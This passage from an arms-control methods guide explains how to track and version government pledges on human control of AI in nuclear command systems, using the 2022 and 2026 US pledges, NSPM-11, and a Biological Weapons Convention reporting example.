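| 3.1 | Spring 2026 | The American report to the NPT conference repeats the 2022 promise without the words "all actions critical to" |
| 4.0 | 5 June 2026 | President Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, rescinds the Biden memorandum and its associated guidance |

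The public pledges of 2022 and 2026 are nearly the same apart from slight rewording. Comparing only the pledges would miss an explicit ban binding agencies that came into force and ended between them. Section 1638 remains, but it does not cover the steps that inform a decision. The Pentagon may have kept the ban in its own orders, or the classified annex to the new memorandum may repeat it. The entry should therefore record that the published ban has ended and that current practice is unknown.

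The framework is easy to overlook. It was in force in June 2025 and prohibited one use, but the Federation of American Scientists wrote that month that no government guidance existed to manage or constrain AI in NC3. The federation's claim that there were no known criteria for judging the other uses was better supported.

### Telling a change of wording from a change of policy

An analyst can start by applying the old and new texts to the same case. An attack warning that reached the president without a human check would break the 2022 pledge but might satisfy the 2026 wording, so the change is worth asking about.

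Comparing a text's official language versions sometimes resolves an ambiguity in one of them. In August 2026, delegates discussing the Biological Weapons Convention noticed that an English text from 2011 asked for information "biannually", which can mean twice a year or every two years. CBW Events reports that the other five official versions all specified every other year. The ambiguity came from the English wording and did not reflect a change in any government's position.

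It also helps to look for other evidence that policy has changed, because an editor can shorten a sentence without changing the policy. A policy change usually produces new orders, training or spending, or leads another office to repeat the new wording. No such evidence has appeared publicly for the shortened American pledge of 2026, so it stays at version 3.1. NSPM-11 needs no further evidence because the memorandum itself cancels an instruction. Policy can also change while the wording stays the same. If a model takes over choosing which alerts an officer sees, "an officer confirms every alert" may remain literally true while the officer's part in the process shrinks.

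### An update procedure

Every entry needs a version number, the date of the last check and the date of the next. Fixed dates help governments as well as compilers. The biological reports are due every 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* tells states that a late report is much better than none. A yearly declaration would suit AI policy too, but the compiler should check more often and respond to particular events. The deadlines below are suggestions.

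| Event | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New statute, directive or presidential order | Write a new version and keep the old one, marked superseded | 7 days |
| A state corrects its own answer | Write a new version and note what prompted the correction | 7 days |
| A reported software update changes what a system does or what people do with its output | Write a new version | 30 days |
| A supplier signs a defence contract or changes its use policy | Save the text and flag any entry it might contradict | 30 days |
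| A new government or defence minister takes office | Recheck all of that state's entries | 90 days |
| A page moves or disappears | Note the date and keep the version number | Next check |
| No known change | Confirm the entry and date the confirmation | Every 3 months |

Routine software patches should not trigger a new version, because important changes would be hard to find among them. The note on what prompted a correction matters because Assad's government and its successor both amended the same declaration. A reader could not tell from a bare list of amendments that Assad's government obstructed the inspectors while its successor searched the sites with them.

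The biological weapons talks offer a simple model for handling disputed readings. Their draft report marks text agreed in formal session in green and text agreed informally in yellow, and puts contested proposals in square brackets. The distinction between formal and informal agreement proved necessary in August, when delegations rejected some paragraphs in formal session that they had accepted informally. An AI baseline could likewise separate readings a government has confirmed in writing, those its officials have offered in conversation, and those it disputes.

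The entry for the 2026 American pledge would include two readings, one requiring a human to take part in every step that informs or executes a decision and the other requiring only one human somewhere in the process. No American official appears to have publicly endorsed either, so the compiler should label both as outside interpretations. The entry should also include the question that would decide between them, which is whether a warning may reach the president before an officer has checked it. If the US government answers, the compiler should date the reply, attach it to the entry and keep the rejected reading on file in case a later administration revives it.
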